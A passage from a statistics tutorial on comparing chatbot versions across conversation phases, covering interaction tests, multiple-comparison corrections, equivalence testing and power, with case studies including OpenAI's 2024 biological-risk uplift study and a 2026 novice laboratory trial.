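z = (D_late − D_early) / √(SE_late² + SE_early² − 2 × Cov)

D is the difference between the arms in a phase, and SE is its standard error. Cov is the covariance between the two differences, which equals r × SE_late × SE_early if early and late scores correlate at r in both arms. The covariance matters because both phases come from the same conversations. If B happens to get more talkative users, its lead is too large in both phases, and subtracting one lead from the other removes most of that error.

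In the coaching example, B's lead grew by 7 − 1 = 6 points. If the early and late averages are uncorrelated, the standard error of that growth is 4.5 points and p = 0.19. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points and p = 0.07, and with a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.0 points and p = 0.005. Readers therefore need the correlation to tell whether the evidence of a change is weak or strong, because the phase table is the same in all three cases.

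The evaluator can subtract each conversation's early average from its late average, then use a t-test to compare the 20 differences in one arm with the 20 in the other. There is no need to calculate the covariance, because the spread of the differences already reflects the correlation.

A graph should show these differences too. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that when the same subjects are measured repeatedly, ordinary error bars don't reflect the correlation between the measurements, so readers can't judge an interaction from them. They recommend plotting the average change in each group with its own error bar.

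Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, ran their tests in the right order. They compared three versions of a chatbot that guides conversations between romantic partners, using 36 couples who rated their closeness before and after. They first tested whether the change in closeness differed between versions, which it did (p < 0.05), and only then looked at each version separately. They also calculated that their sample could reliably detect only large effects, and they urged caution because the difference between versions was slightly below that size.

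### AURA's late decline compared with its early phase

Tang and Shang say that the version of AURA that explored 15% of the time could not adjust as the conversation moved on. That is a claim about a change between phases, but they compared the versions only within each phase. Their published means and standard deviations allow a rough interaction test.

The 15% version gained 0.011 more than the baseline in the early phase and 0.126 less in the late phase, so the contrast between the phases is −0.126 − 0.011 = −0.137. With 20 conversations per arm and no correlation between the phases, the contrast has a standard error of 0.071 and a p-value of about 0.06, compared with the published 0.025 for the late phase alone.

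If only 15 conversations per arm reached the late phase, as the published statistics suggest, p rises to about 0.08. A proper interaction test would also drop the unfinished conversations from the early phase, because they have no late score. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, p would be about 0.11. These p-values are not in the paper, and none of them is corrected for the number of comparisons Tang and Shang could have made.

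The correlation between early and late changes is unknown and could raise or lower the p-value. With 20 conversations per arm, a correlation of 0.2 would lower p from 0.06 to 0.04, and a correlation of −0.2 would raise it to 0.09.

A comparison of the 15% and 30% versions supports Tang and Shang's explanation better. The 30% version's advantage in change over the 15% version grew by 0.175 from the early phase to the late one. On the same assumptions, p is about 0.008 with 20 conversations per arm and 0.02 with 15. Tang and Shang don't report this test, although it is close to the one their design principle requires. But these two versions had the lowest and highest late changes of the four arms, so picking them after seeing the table tends to produce a large gap. The 15% version also entered the late phase with an unusually high score, which would probably have fallen whichever explanation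 is right.

### Why it takes more data to detect a change

In a clinical trial, researchers often compare a treatment's effect in two subgroups, such as men and women. If each subgroup contains half the patients, each subgroup's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between the two estimates, called the interaction, has the sum of their variances, which is four times the variance of the overall estimate. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes et al., 2004) found that a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect. A trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only 29% power for such an interaction.

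An interaction that large is also unusual. If B leads by four points on average, an interaction of equal size means its lead grows from two points in the early phase to six in the late phase. If the lead grows only from three points to five, the interaction is half as large, and the required sample increases by another factor of four.

Phases have an advantage over subgroups because every conversation contributes to both phases. If the two phases are equally variable and have a correlation of r, the variance of the change relative to the variance of the overall difference is

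4 × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

When r = 0, the factor is four, as it is for subgroups. It falls to one at r = 0.6, and above that a change is easier to detect than an overall difference of the same size. The table applies this to the coaching chatbots, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points in each phase and 80% power. The overall lead is the average of the leads in the early and late phases.

| Correlation between phases | Conversations per arm to detect a 4-point overall lead | Conversations per arm to detect 4 points of growth in the lead |
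|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | about 75 | about 100 |
| 0.8 | about 90 | about 40 |

Users' constant traits make the phases similar, so an evaluator who scores phases by their average level may have a reasonable chance of detecting a change. Scoring phases by the change within them, as Tang and Shang did, loses most of this advantage. Even if the true contrast in AURA were exactly 0.137, an evaluation with 20 conversations per arm would miss it about half the time.

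### Why significant differences from small studies are too large

With 20 conversations per arm, the coaching company needs a difference of at least 6.4 points for a significant result in any phase. If B's true late lead is four points, any significant estimate in B's favour will overstate it by at least 60%.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose that before researchers trust a significant result, they calculate the risk that the estimate has the wrong sign and the risk that it is far from the true effect size. The table gives both risks for one phase of the coaching evaluation, using a normal approximation.

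| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7.5 points | 19% |
| 2 points | 10% | 7.6 points | 5% |
| 4 points | 24% | 8.1 points | under 1% |
| 9 points | 81% | 10.0 points | almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same whether the true difference is one, two or four points. B's observed late lead of seven points is therefore weak evidence about which of these is closest to the truth. Gelman (2017) concludes more generally that when effects are small and data are noisy, researchers can easily get apparent successes but have trouble replicating them.

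The same problem affects planning a follow-up study. Gelman and Carlin advise basing the calculation on realistic outside estimates of the effect, because estimates from the current study or from isolated published studies can be too large. For AURA's late decline, Tang and Shang report a standardised difference of 0.862. With 15 conversations per arm, a difference had to be at least 0.75 to be significant. A replication would need about 22 conversations per arm for 80% power if the true difference is 0.862, but about 86 if it is half as large. With only 22, it would probably miss the smaller effect.

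### When a phase shows no significant difference

The claim that B's lead emerged late implies that B had no lead early on. The early p-value of 0.75 does not show this, because the early confidence interval includes leads as large as the seven points observed later.

To show that two versions are practically equal, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
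2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference at or above the positive margin, and separately whether they rule out one at or below the negative margin.
3. Conclude that the versions are equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% threshold.

This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests is one-sided at the 5% level, which leaves 5% outside each end of the interval.

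The 90% interval for B's early lead runs from −4.3 to 6.3 points, which is enough to establish equivalence within ±7 points but not within ±5. With 20 conversations per arm, even identical observed averages would not establish equivalence within ±5 points, because the interval would still extend 5.3 points each way. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ±3 points, the company would need about 190 conversations per arm, assuming the versions really are equal.

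AURA's early phase has the same weakness. Assuming 20 conversations per arm, the 90% interval for the 15% version's early difference from the baseline runs from about −0.08 to +0.10, so the early result is compatible with a deficit almost two-thirds the size of the late one.

### Did an AI dialogue's advantage fade?

A 2026 reanalysis of a larger study by Corbett and Tangen shows how much these distinctions can matter. They had recruited 375 people who firmly believed a misconception about psychology. Each had a personalised dialogue with an AI that challenged the misconception, read a textbook passage that corrected it, or talked with an AI about something neutral. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months.

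Belief was 9.8 points lower immediately after the AI dialogue than immediately after the textbook passage (p = 0.013). Two months later, the published difference was 8.1 points (p = 0.098), and the article described it as no longer statistically reliable. Readers could conclude that the AI dialogue's advantage had faded.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) used a single model of all three follow-ups to test whether the AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook changed. The advantage shrank by 1.6 points between the immediate test and two months (95% confidence interval −5.1 to 8.2, p = 0.65). Belief rose again by a similar amount in both groups, 6.0 points after the dialogue and 4.5 after the textbook.

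Much of the apparent convergence came from how the original analysis calculated significance. The two-month comparison included only the 311 people with complete data and was corrected for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, its p-value would have been 0.039. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues analysed the data in five ways and found a two-month advantage of 7.5 to 8.2 points, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.080. An evaluator who checked only whether p was below 0.05 could have reported either that the advantage lasted or that it disappeared, depending on the analysis.

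The reanalysis also doesn't prove that the advantage stayed the same. The 90% interval for the change runs from −4.1 to 7.2 points, which lies inside margins of ±7.5 but not ±5. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues chose the margins after the data were available, and they note that 7.5 points is about three-quarters of the original advantage. With a margin that wide, losing most of the benefit would count as no change. They therefore conclude only that they detected no change.

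Separate tests can also hide a change when both phases are significant. The AI dialogue's advantage over the neutral conversation was significant both immediately and at two months, so separate tests would suggest that it persisted. But it had shrunk from 36.6 points to 20.8, a significant change (p < 0.001).

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also worked out how much each group had changed. Belief rose by 6.0 points after the AI dialogue and fell by 9.8 points after the neutral conversation, so about 62% of the shrinkage in the gap came from the comparison group. This figure depends on the assumption that the people who dropped out did not differ in unmeasured ways from those who stayed. An evaluator who finds that B's lead has shrunk should likewise check whether B got worse or A got better.

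### What medical researchers learned from subgroups

Medical researchers have argued for decades about when to believe that a treatment works in one group of patients but not in another. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2 (1988), a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. The investigators also split the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be.

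| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All others | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |

Aspirin seemed slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra, though not significantly so, and very beneficial for everyone else (p < 0.00001). If aspirin reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, about 44% of trials would still find no significant benefit in a group as small as the Gemini and Libra one.

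An interaction test on the numbers in the table gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would normally count as strong evidence that aspirin works differently for Gemini and Libra than for the other signs. The p-value is so low because the investigators picked the two signs after seeing the results. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs. If aspirin worked equally well for all signs and each had the same number of patients, the pair for which aspirin looked least effective would still differ from the other ten signs by about 2.1 standard errors on average. An interaction test therefore avoids the mistake of comparing p-values, but an evaluator who searches for the most striking phase can still get a false finding.

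Researchers have developed credibility criteria to deal with both problems. In general, a subgroup finding is more believable if the researchers tested few subgroups, named them in advance, predicted which would benefit more, found a significant interaction and saw the same pattern in an independent study. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) turned criteria like these into a checklist called ICEMAN, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. Under ICEMAN, chance counts as an unlikely explanation only if the interaction test's p-value is 0.005 or lower. The table below applies ICEMAN's five questions for single trials to AURA.

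| ICEMAN's question, paraphrased | The 15% version's late decline |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No, they did not predict a late decline |
| Does earlier evidence support the finding? | Tang's dissertation reports the same conversations again, so it adds none |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | No, p is between about 0.06 and 0.11 |
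| Did the researchers test few subgroups, or allow for the number? | They ran nine phase tests without a correction |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They named the three phases in advance, but nothing about the task sets the boundaries at exchanges 5 and 10 |

The criteria need some adjustment for phases because medical subgroups are normally based on traits patients have before treatment, such as age or star sign, which aspirin can't change. A later phase begins after the chatbot has influenced the conversation, so the arms may no longer be comparable. Some users may have left, and the rest may be talking about different things. Even a significant, well-planned interaction test then shows only that the difference between the arms changed, not that the chatbot's late behaviour caused the change.

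Unlike star signs, phases also have an order. A real change will often be gradual, so a lead that grows from early to middle to late is more plausible than one that appears only in the middle. An evaluator can therefore predict a steady trend, or model the whole conversation without splitting it into phases.

The results also differ in how they can be used. If a treatment helps only some patients, doctors can give it only to those patients. But a company that finds B better only in the late phase can't assume that switching users from A to B at exchange 11 would bring the same benefit, because every late exchange with B in the evaluation followed ten earlier ones with B. To find out, the company would have to add an arm in which users switch from A to B.

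## Which corrections work with few phases and few conversations, and what do they cost?

A correction for multiple tests makes each test harder to pass, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding near 5%. In the coaching example, version B's late lead has a p-value of 0.033, but the company tested three phases to find it. The three most common corrections all turn 0.033 into about 0.10, so the late lead is no longer significant.

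### The same three p-values under different corrections

The corrections give different answers when the evidence is stronger. Suppose the company triples its evaluation to 60 conversations per arm and gets the same averages. B still leads by one, four and seven points, but the standard error falls from 3.2 to 1.8 points. Readers can compare every p-value in this table directly with 0.05.

| Phase | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Maximum statistic |
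|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Late | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. With three phases, this is the same as requiring a p-value of at most 0.05 / 3, or about 0.0167, in each phase. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the phases are correlated, and a reader can apply it to any published table of p-values.

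Sture Holm published a less strict version in 1979:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. If it is larger, stop, and no phase is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, and stop if it is larger.
4. Compare the largest with 0.05.

In the example, the late phase passes easily, but the middle phase fails because 0.030 is above 0.025. Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's. If the late difference is real, a false positive can only occur in the other two phases, so a threshold of 0.025 for each is strict enough. An evaluator who has all the p-values can use Holm's procedure and keep every finding that Bonferroni's would give, sometimes with additional ones.

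In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Their procedure works from the largest p-value down. With three phases, the evaluator compares the largest with 0.05, the next with 0.033 and the smallest with 0.0167. The first one to pass is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. The middle phase now passes, because its p-value of 0.030 is below 0.033.

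That extra finding comes with a higher risk of false ones. Suppose the late difference is real and obvious, and the early and middle phases are independent with no real difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then wrongly declares at least one of those two phases significant in 6.6% of evaluations, compared with 4.9% for Holm's. A few false leads are acceptable when someone is screening 200 measures, but a phase table usually leads to one claim about one phase, so Holm's procedure suits it better.

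The maximum-statistic method takes advantage of the correlation between phases. It needs the scores for each conversation, so readers can't apply it to a published table.

1. For each phase, divide the difference between the arms by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the version labels among the conversations, keeping each conversation's phase scores together.
3. Recalculate the three statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
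4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. For each phase, find the share of shuffles in which the recorded maximum was at least as large as the phase's actual statistic. Count the real labelling as one of the shuffles. This share is the corrected p-value.

Each conversation stays whole, so the shuffled data have the same correlation between phases as the real data, and a higher correlation makes the correction smaller. For the original evaluation with 20 conversations per arm, the late p-value of 0.033 would become about 0.096 with uncorrelated phases, 0.085 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.067 with a correlation of 0.8. (These figures and the last column of the table use a normal approximation instead of actual shuffles. The column assumes a correlation of 0.5 and, like Holm's procedure, drops a phase from the comparison once it is significant.)

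The method assumes that two equally good versions would produce equally variable scores. It also needs a score for every conversation in every phase, which is impossible when some conversations end early.

With gatekeeping, the evaluator tests the whole conversation first and tests the phases only if that result is significant. The original coaching evaluation had an overall p-value of 0.21, so the company would have stopped after the first test. With 60 conversations per arm, the overall p-value is 0.030, so the company may test the phases.

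A gate alone gives full protection only when the versions don't differ in any phase. If a real difference in the late phase opens the gate, uncorrected tests of the other two phases produce at least one false positive up to 9.75% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by testing the phases in Holm's order with thresholds of 0.025, 0.025 and 0.05. With only two phases, the gate needs no added correction, because if the versions really differ in one phase, at most one other phase can produce a false positive.

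Gatekeeping suits a company that mainly wants to know whether B is better overall, but it is a poor choice for safety testing because a chatbot that fails only late in a conversation may look normal on average.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends a similar order for comparing several models, first one overall test and then corrected tests of each pair. In 2,000 simulated comparisons of four equally good models, uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

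Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033 in a different but equally defensible analysis of the same answers, with a p-value of 0.0034.

### Who decides what the family is?

The size of a correction depends on how many tests count as one family. The table applies the Bonferroni correction to the two significant score changes that Tang and Shang reported for AURA, the survey chatbot. Their paper does not include the corrected values.

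| Result | Uncorrected p-value | Tests in the family | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% version, whole conversation | 0.044 | The three planned comparisons with the baseline | 0.13 |
| 15% version, late phase | 0.025 | That version's three phases | 0.075 |
| 15% version, late phase | 0.025 | All nine phase tests | 0.225 |
| 15% version, late phase | 0.025 | Nine phase tests and three overall tests | 0.30 |

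Neither result remains significant after correction. Holm's procedure gives the same adjusted p-values as Bonferroni here, because each result has the smallest p-value in its family. A maximum-statistic correction that accounted for the shared baseline would give the overall result an adjusted p-value of about 0.11, assuming the arms are equally variable.

Tang and Shang describe the three overall comparisons as planned, but each of the three could still produce a false positive, and a win over the baseline by any one configuration would have counted as a success for AURA.

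The late decline could be significant after correcting for three tests but not after correcting for nine. The means and standard deviations in AURA's phase table imply a p-value of about 0.010, rather than the published 0.025, if all 20 conversations per arm reached the late phase. Correcting for three tests would raise 0.010 to 0.03, and correcting for nine would raise it to 0.09.

A reasonable rule is to count every test that could have supported the same kind of claim. Tang and Shang interpreted even non-significant changes in other versions and phases, and would presumably have interpreted significant ones too, so all nine tests belong in the family.

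Gatekeeping would have ruled out the late result. The 15% version's overall p-value was 0.078, so its phases would have gone untested. The 30% version would have passed an uncorrected gate, but none of its phase changes was significant. The weakness of a gate is that a single overall test can't detect a pattern like the one in AURA, where the 15% version gained more than the baseline overall but less in the late phase.

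The family should include tests that the evaluator ran but did not highlight. Chandrahas makes this point with a public table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions. The ranking shows eight gaps between neighbouring models, but Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant, each with a p-value of 0.065. Without it, a standard test on the reported accuracies gives those three p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

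The result also depends on the choice of error rate. The other 33 pairs differ so clearly that all 36 would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Holm's procedure sets a stricter threshold for the last three pairs because it limits the chance of even one mistake in the whole ranking.

### When there are too few conversations to pass

An exact permutation test goes through every possible way of assigning the conversations to the two arms. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Eight conversations can be split into two arms of four in 70 ways. Even if every conversation in one arm scores higher than every conversation in the other, swapping the arms gives an equally large difference, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or 0.029.

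| Conversations per arm | Possible assignments | Lowest possible p-value | Can pass Bonferroni for three phases (0.0167)? | Can pass Bonferroni for nine tests (0.0056)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | No | No |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | No | No |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |

With four conversations per arm, exact tests of three phases can't produce a significant result after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. The maximum-statistic method can, because it compares the real assignment with all 70 possible assignments at once. Its corrected p-value can be as low as 0.029, but only if no other assignment produces a larger statistic in any phase.

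A t-test has no such floor and can give a p-value of 0.001 with four conversations per arm. But it relies on the averages being normally distributed, which nobody can check with eight conversations.

The smallest p-value a test can produce depends on the unit of analysis. If the evaluator treats AURA's four simulated students as the independent units, each contributes one difference between the arms. An exact test that flips the signs of those differences has only 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, so its two-sided p-value can't go below 2/16, or 0.125, and no result could be significant at the 0.05 level even without a correction.

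With 20 conversations per arm, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the conversations to the two arms, so the computer tries a random sample of them. The lowest possible p-value then depends on the number of shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles it is 1/10,001, or 0.0036 after correction for 36 tests. Chandrahas reports exactly that value for all five significant gaps in the model ranking. Because the calculation could not produce a lower value, readers can learn little from it about how strong the evidence is. An evaluator who plans many tests should run more shuffles, which takes only more computing time.

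### What a correction costs in power

A correction reduces false positives by requiring stronger evidence, so it also misses more real differences. The table shows the power to detect a difference of d = 0.8 (eight points on the coaching scale) in one phase.

| Correction | Threshold for the phase | Power with 20 conversations per arm | Conversations per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.69 | 26 |
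| Maximum statistic, phases correlated at 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.58 | 32 |
| Maximum statistic, phases correlated at 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.54 | 34 |
| Bonferroni, three phases | 0.0167 | 0.52 | 35 |
| Bonferroni, nine tests | 0.0056 | 0.36 | 43 |

Correcting for three phases lowers the chance of detecting a real effect from about two in three to about one in two. To restore the lost power, the company needs about a third more conversations for three tests than for one, and about two-thirds more for nine. That may be too expensive with human participants, but when a language model plays the users, the company only has to run the script for longer.

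The company can also divide the 5% unequally, provided it does so before it sees the results. If it is mainly worried about late failures, it can test the late phase at a threshold of 0.04 and the other two at 0.005 each. The late phase then keeps a power of about 0.66, but the company will miss most early and middle differences of ordinary size.

### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against all corrections in a 1990 article, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. A correction starts from the assumption that chance explains every pattern. Rothman considered this a strange assumption for scientists, who study nature because they expect to find regularities in it. Corrections also lead researchers to miss real effects, and he thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

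Part of this objection applies well to chatbots, because two versions almost certainly differ at least slightly in every phase, so the assumption of no difference anywhere is rarely true. But a small evaluation can still favour the wrong version. If B truly leads by one point in a phase, about a fifth of significant results from evaluations with 20 conversations per arm will favour A.

If the company picked the late phase because its result was significant, it has to adjust the p-value for that choice. Having looked at the early phase too then weakens the evidence about the late phase, even though the late scores and the estimated seven-point lead stay the same.

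Rothman's advice therefore works for an evaluator who reports every phase and treats a significant result as a lead to follow up. It doesn't justify basing a general rule on that result, as Tang and Shang did.

In safety testing, missing a danger may be far worse than a false alarm, which can justify skipping the correction. Suppose 1 in 10 new versions of a chatbot has a real problem of d = 0.8 in one of three independent phases, and the company tests 20 conversations per arm. Without a correction, the chance of detecting the problem rises from 52% to 69%, and the chance of a false alarm about a sound version rises from 5% to 14%. Skipping the correction is worthwhile if a missed problem is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 100 versions has such a problem, a miss has to be about 50 times as bad.

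A company that considers misses this serious has no reason to keep each test at the uncorrected 5% level. It could accept a 20% chance of at least one false alarm and test each of the three phases at 0.067, which gives a power of about 0.74. A false alarm might only mean running another 100 simulated conversations. Stating the accepted rate is better than dropping the correction, because readers then know how often to expect a false alarm.

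Whether correcting is the stricter choice also depends on what the company wants to claim. A correction makes it harder to claim that B gives better answers late in a conversation, but easier to claim that tests found no significant sign of danger. Adding more measures makes the second claim easier still. To claim that B is acceptably safe in every phase, the company needs a test in each phase that rules out a harmful difference. Those tests don't need a correction, because the company can make the claim only if every test passes.

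### OpenAI's biological-risk study

This dispute became public over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students find information relevant to making biological weapons. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4.

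Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of the process. OpenAI compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher.

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, and none of the 50 tests was significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50, each test had to reach p = 0.001. With 25 people on each side of the comparison, a one-sided test at that threshold has 80% power only for a difference of about d = 1.2 or larger, compared with d = 0.7 for a single test at 0.05. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

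OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. It also raised a safety objection to its own methods, writing that common statistical practice aims to limit false positives, but that false negatives may be much worse when an evaluation is meant to warn of danger.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the footnote undermined the study's conclusion. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate, so it needed one test of all the accuracy scores together, with no correction. In his view, corrections are for researchers who try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis, and an inappropriate correction here had understated a possible danger, probably by accident.

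Marcus is right that a single main question calls for a single main test. Splitting it into 50 small tests loses statistical power that no later correction can restore. His argument is strongest if the researchers chose total accuracy as the main measure before they saw the data. OpenAI's report doesn't name a main measure in advance, and OpenAI tested four other measures that could also have suggested a danger. The footnote gives no p-value, so readers can't tell whether the accuracy result would still be significant after a much milder correction for five measures.

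Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. In all five tasks, more experts reached a high accuracy score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance, but the five results aren't independent because the same 50 experts did every task. If the group differences correlate at 0.5 across tasks, all five results would go in the predicted direction by chance 1 time in 6.

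Marcus also pointed out that in one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of 25 without it. A one-sided exact test of those counts gives p = 0.17 before any correction.

Marcus also stressed that a non-significant result in such small groups doesn't prove there is no effect. Some readers took it that way. A forum post on the viability of bioterrorism attacks was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had reported a possible mild benefit to experts. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) suggested that even OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the study showed.

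Marcus called for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction.

### A later trial with one main outcome

A trial two years later came closer to that design, though it tested novices doing laboratory work instead of experts answering questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading language models. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, and the staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

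Hong and colleagues preregistered one main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of 76 without it (p = 0.759). Success in each of four tasks was a secondary outcome. The researchers did not correct those four tests, arguing that each task measured a distinct laboratory skill and that a correction would be too conservative.

None of the four tests was significant among all participants. The closest was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). These p-values were not corrected for testing four tasks. Correction would raise them to 0.24 and 0.10, so only the second result would lose significance.

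That second result also comes from comparing people selected by their attendance after the trial began. The two arms lost almost the same number of people, 12 and 13, but those who remained may still not have been comparable.

The abstract reports no significant difference in any task, but the discussion section states that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance", partly because people with AI succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). That was one of five exploratory comparisons of time, and correcting for all five would raise the p-value to 0.10. The cell culture result is promising, but it is an uncorrected secondary outcome and isn't significant among all participants, so it doesn't establish an improvement.

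The argument against correcting is stronger for laboratory tasks than for conversation phases. Someone assessing risk may want to know separately whether AI helps people grow cells and whether it helps them copy DNA, and could act on either answer alone. The early, middle and late phases of a coaching chat usually measure the same skill with the same score. An evaluator who would report a difference in whichever phase showed one therefore has three chances of a false finding for a single claim.

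The trial also shows that choosing one main outcome does not guarantee enough power. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that those models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

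Hong and colleagues saw that few people had finished the tasks, so they fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average. They label this analysis post hoc. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate reduction in success and a large increase.

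## Can a conversation be analysed without cutting it into phases?

Corrections reduce false findings from phase tests, but each test still uses only a third of the conversation. An evaluator can instead describe how each conversation changes from start to finish and compare the two versions once.

### One number per conversation

Medical researchers often have the same kind of data, such as blood samples taken from each patient through the day. In *Analysis of serial measurements in medical research*, Matthews, Altman and colleagues (1990) criticised the common practice of comparing two groups separately at each time point. They argued that it can be statistically invalid and can leave the medical question unanswered. They recommended reducing each patient's measurements to one number chosen to address that question, such as a peak or a rate of change, and comparing those numbers between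 the groups.

Suppose the coaching company has only five conversations with each version and scores them at exchanges 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. These scores are invented:

| Conversation | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | Slope | Last − first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 49 | 47 | 52 | 48 | 51 | +0.5 | +2 |
| A2 | 60 | 58 | 59 | 54 | 55 | −1.4 | −5 |
| A3 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 61 | 63 | +0.9 | +5 |
| A4 | 66 | 69 | 64 | 65 | 65 | −0.6 | −1 |
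| A5 | 72 | 70 | 74 | 73 | 71 | +0.1 | −1 |
| B1 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 53 | 54 | +2.6 | +10 |
| B2 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 59 | +0.4 | +3 |
| B3 | 59 | 60 | 64 | 65 | 66 | +1.9 | +7 |
| B4 | 63 | 67 | 66 | 72 | 76 | +3.1 | +13 |
| B5 | 72 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 75 | +1.0 | +3 |

The slope belongs to the straight line that best fits the five scores, in points per step of three exchanges. For five evenly spaced scores it is (2 × fifth + fourth − second − 2 × first) / 10. Ordinary t-tests on these ten conversations give:

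| Measure | Difference (B − A) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange 3 | −2.2 | 0.72 |
| Exchange 6 | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| Exchange 9 | +0.4 | 0.94 |
| Exchange 12 | +4.4 | 0.50 |
| Exchange 15 | +5.0 | 0.40 |
| Average of all five | +1.5 | 0.80 |
| Slope | +1.9 per step | 0.018 |
| Last − first | +7.2 | 0.023 |

No single exchange shows a difference close to significance, because users differ by more than 20 points, which is too much variation to detect a gap of five. The slope measures change within each conversation, which removes those differences between users. An exact permutation test of the slopes gives p = 0.032.

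The company still has to choose the measure before it sees the scores. If it had tried the average, the slope and the last-minus-first score and reported the best, a Bonferroni correction would raise the slope's p-value to 0.055.

The slope and the last-minus-first score measure nearly the same thing, but the slope is less noisy when there are many exchanges. If all 15 exchanges are scored and the noise in each score is independent, the total change implied by the slope has about a third of the noise variance of the last-minus-first score.

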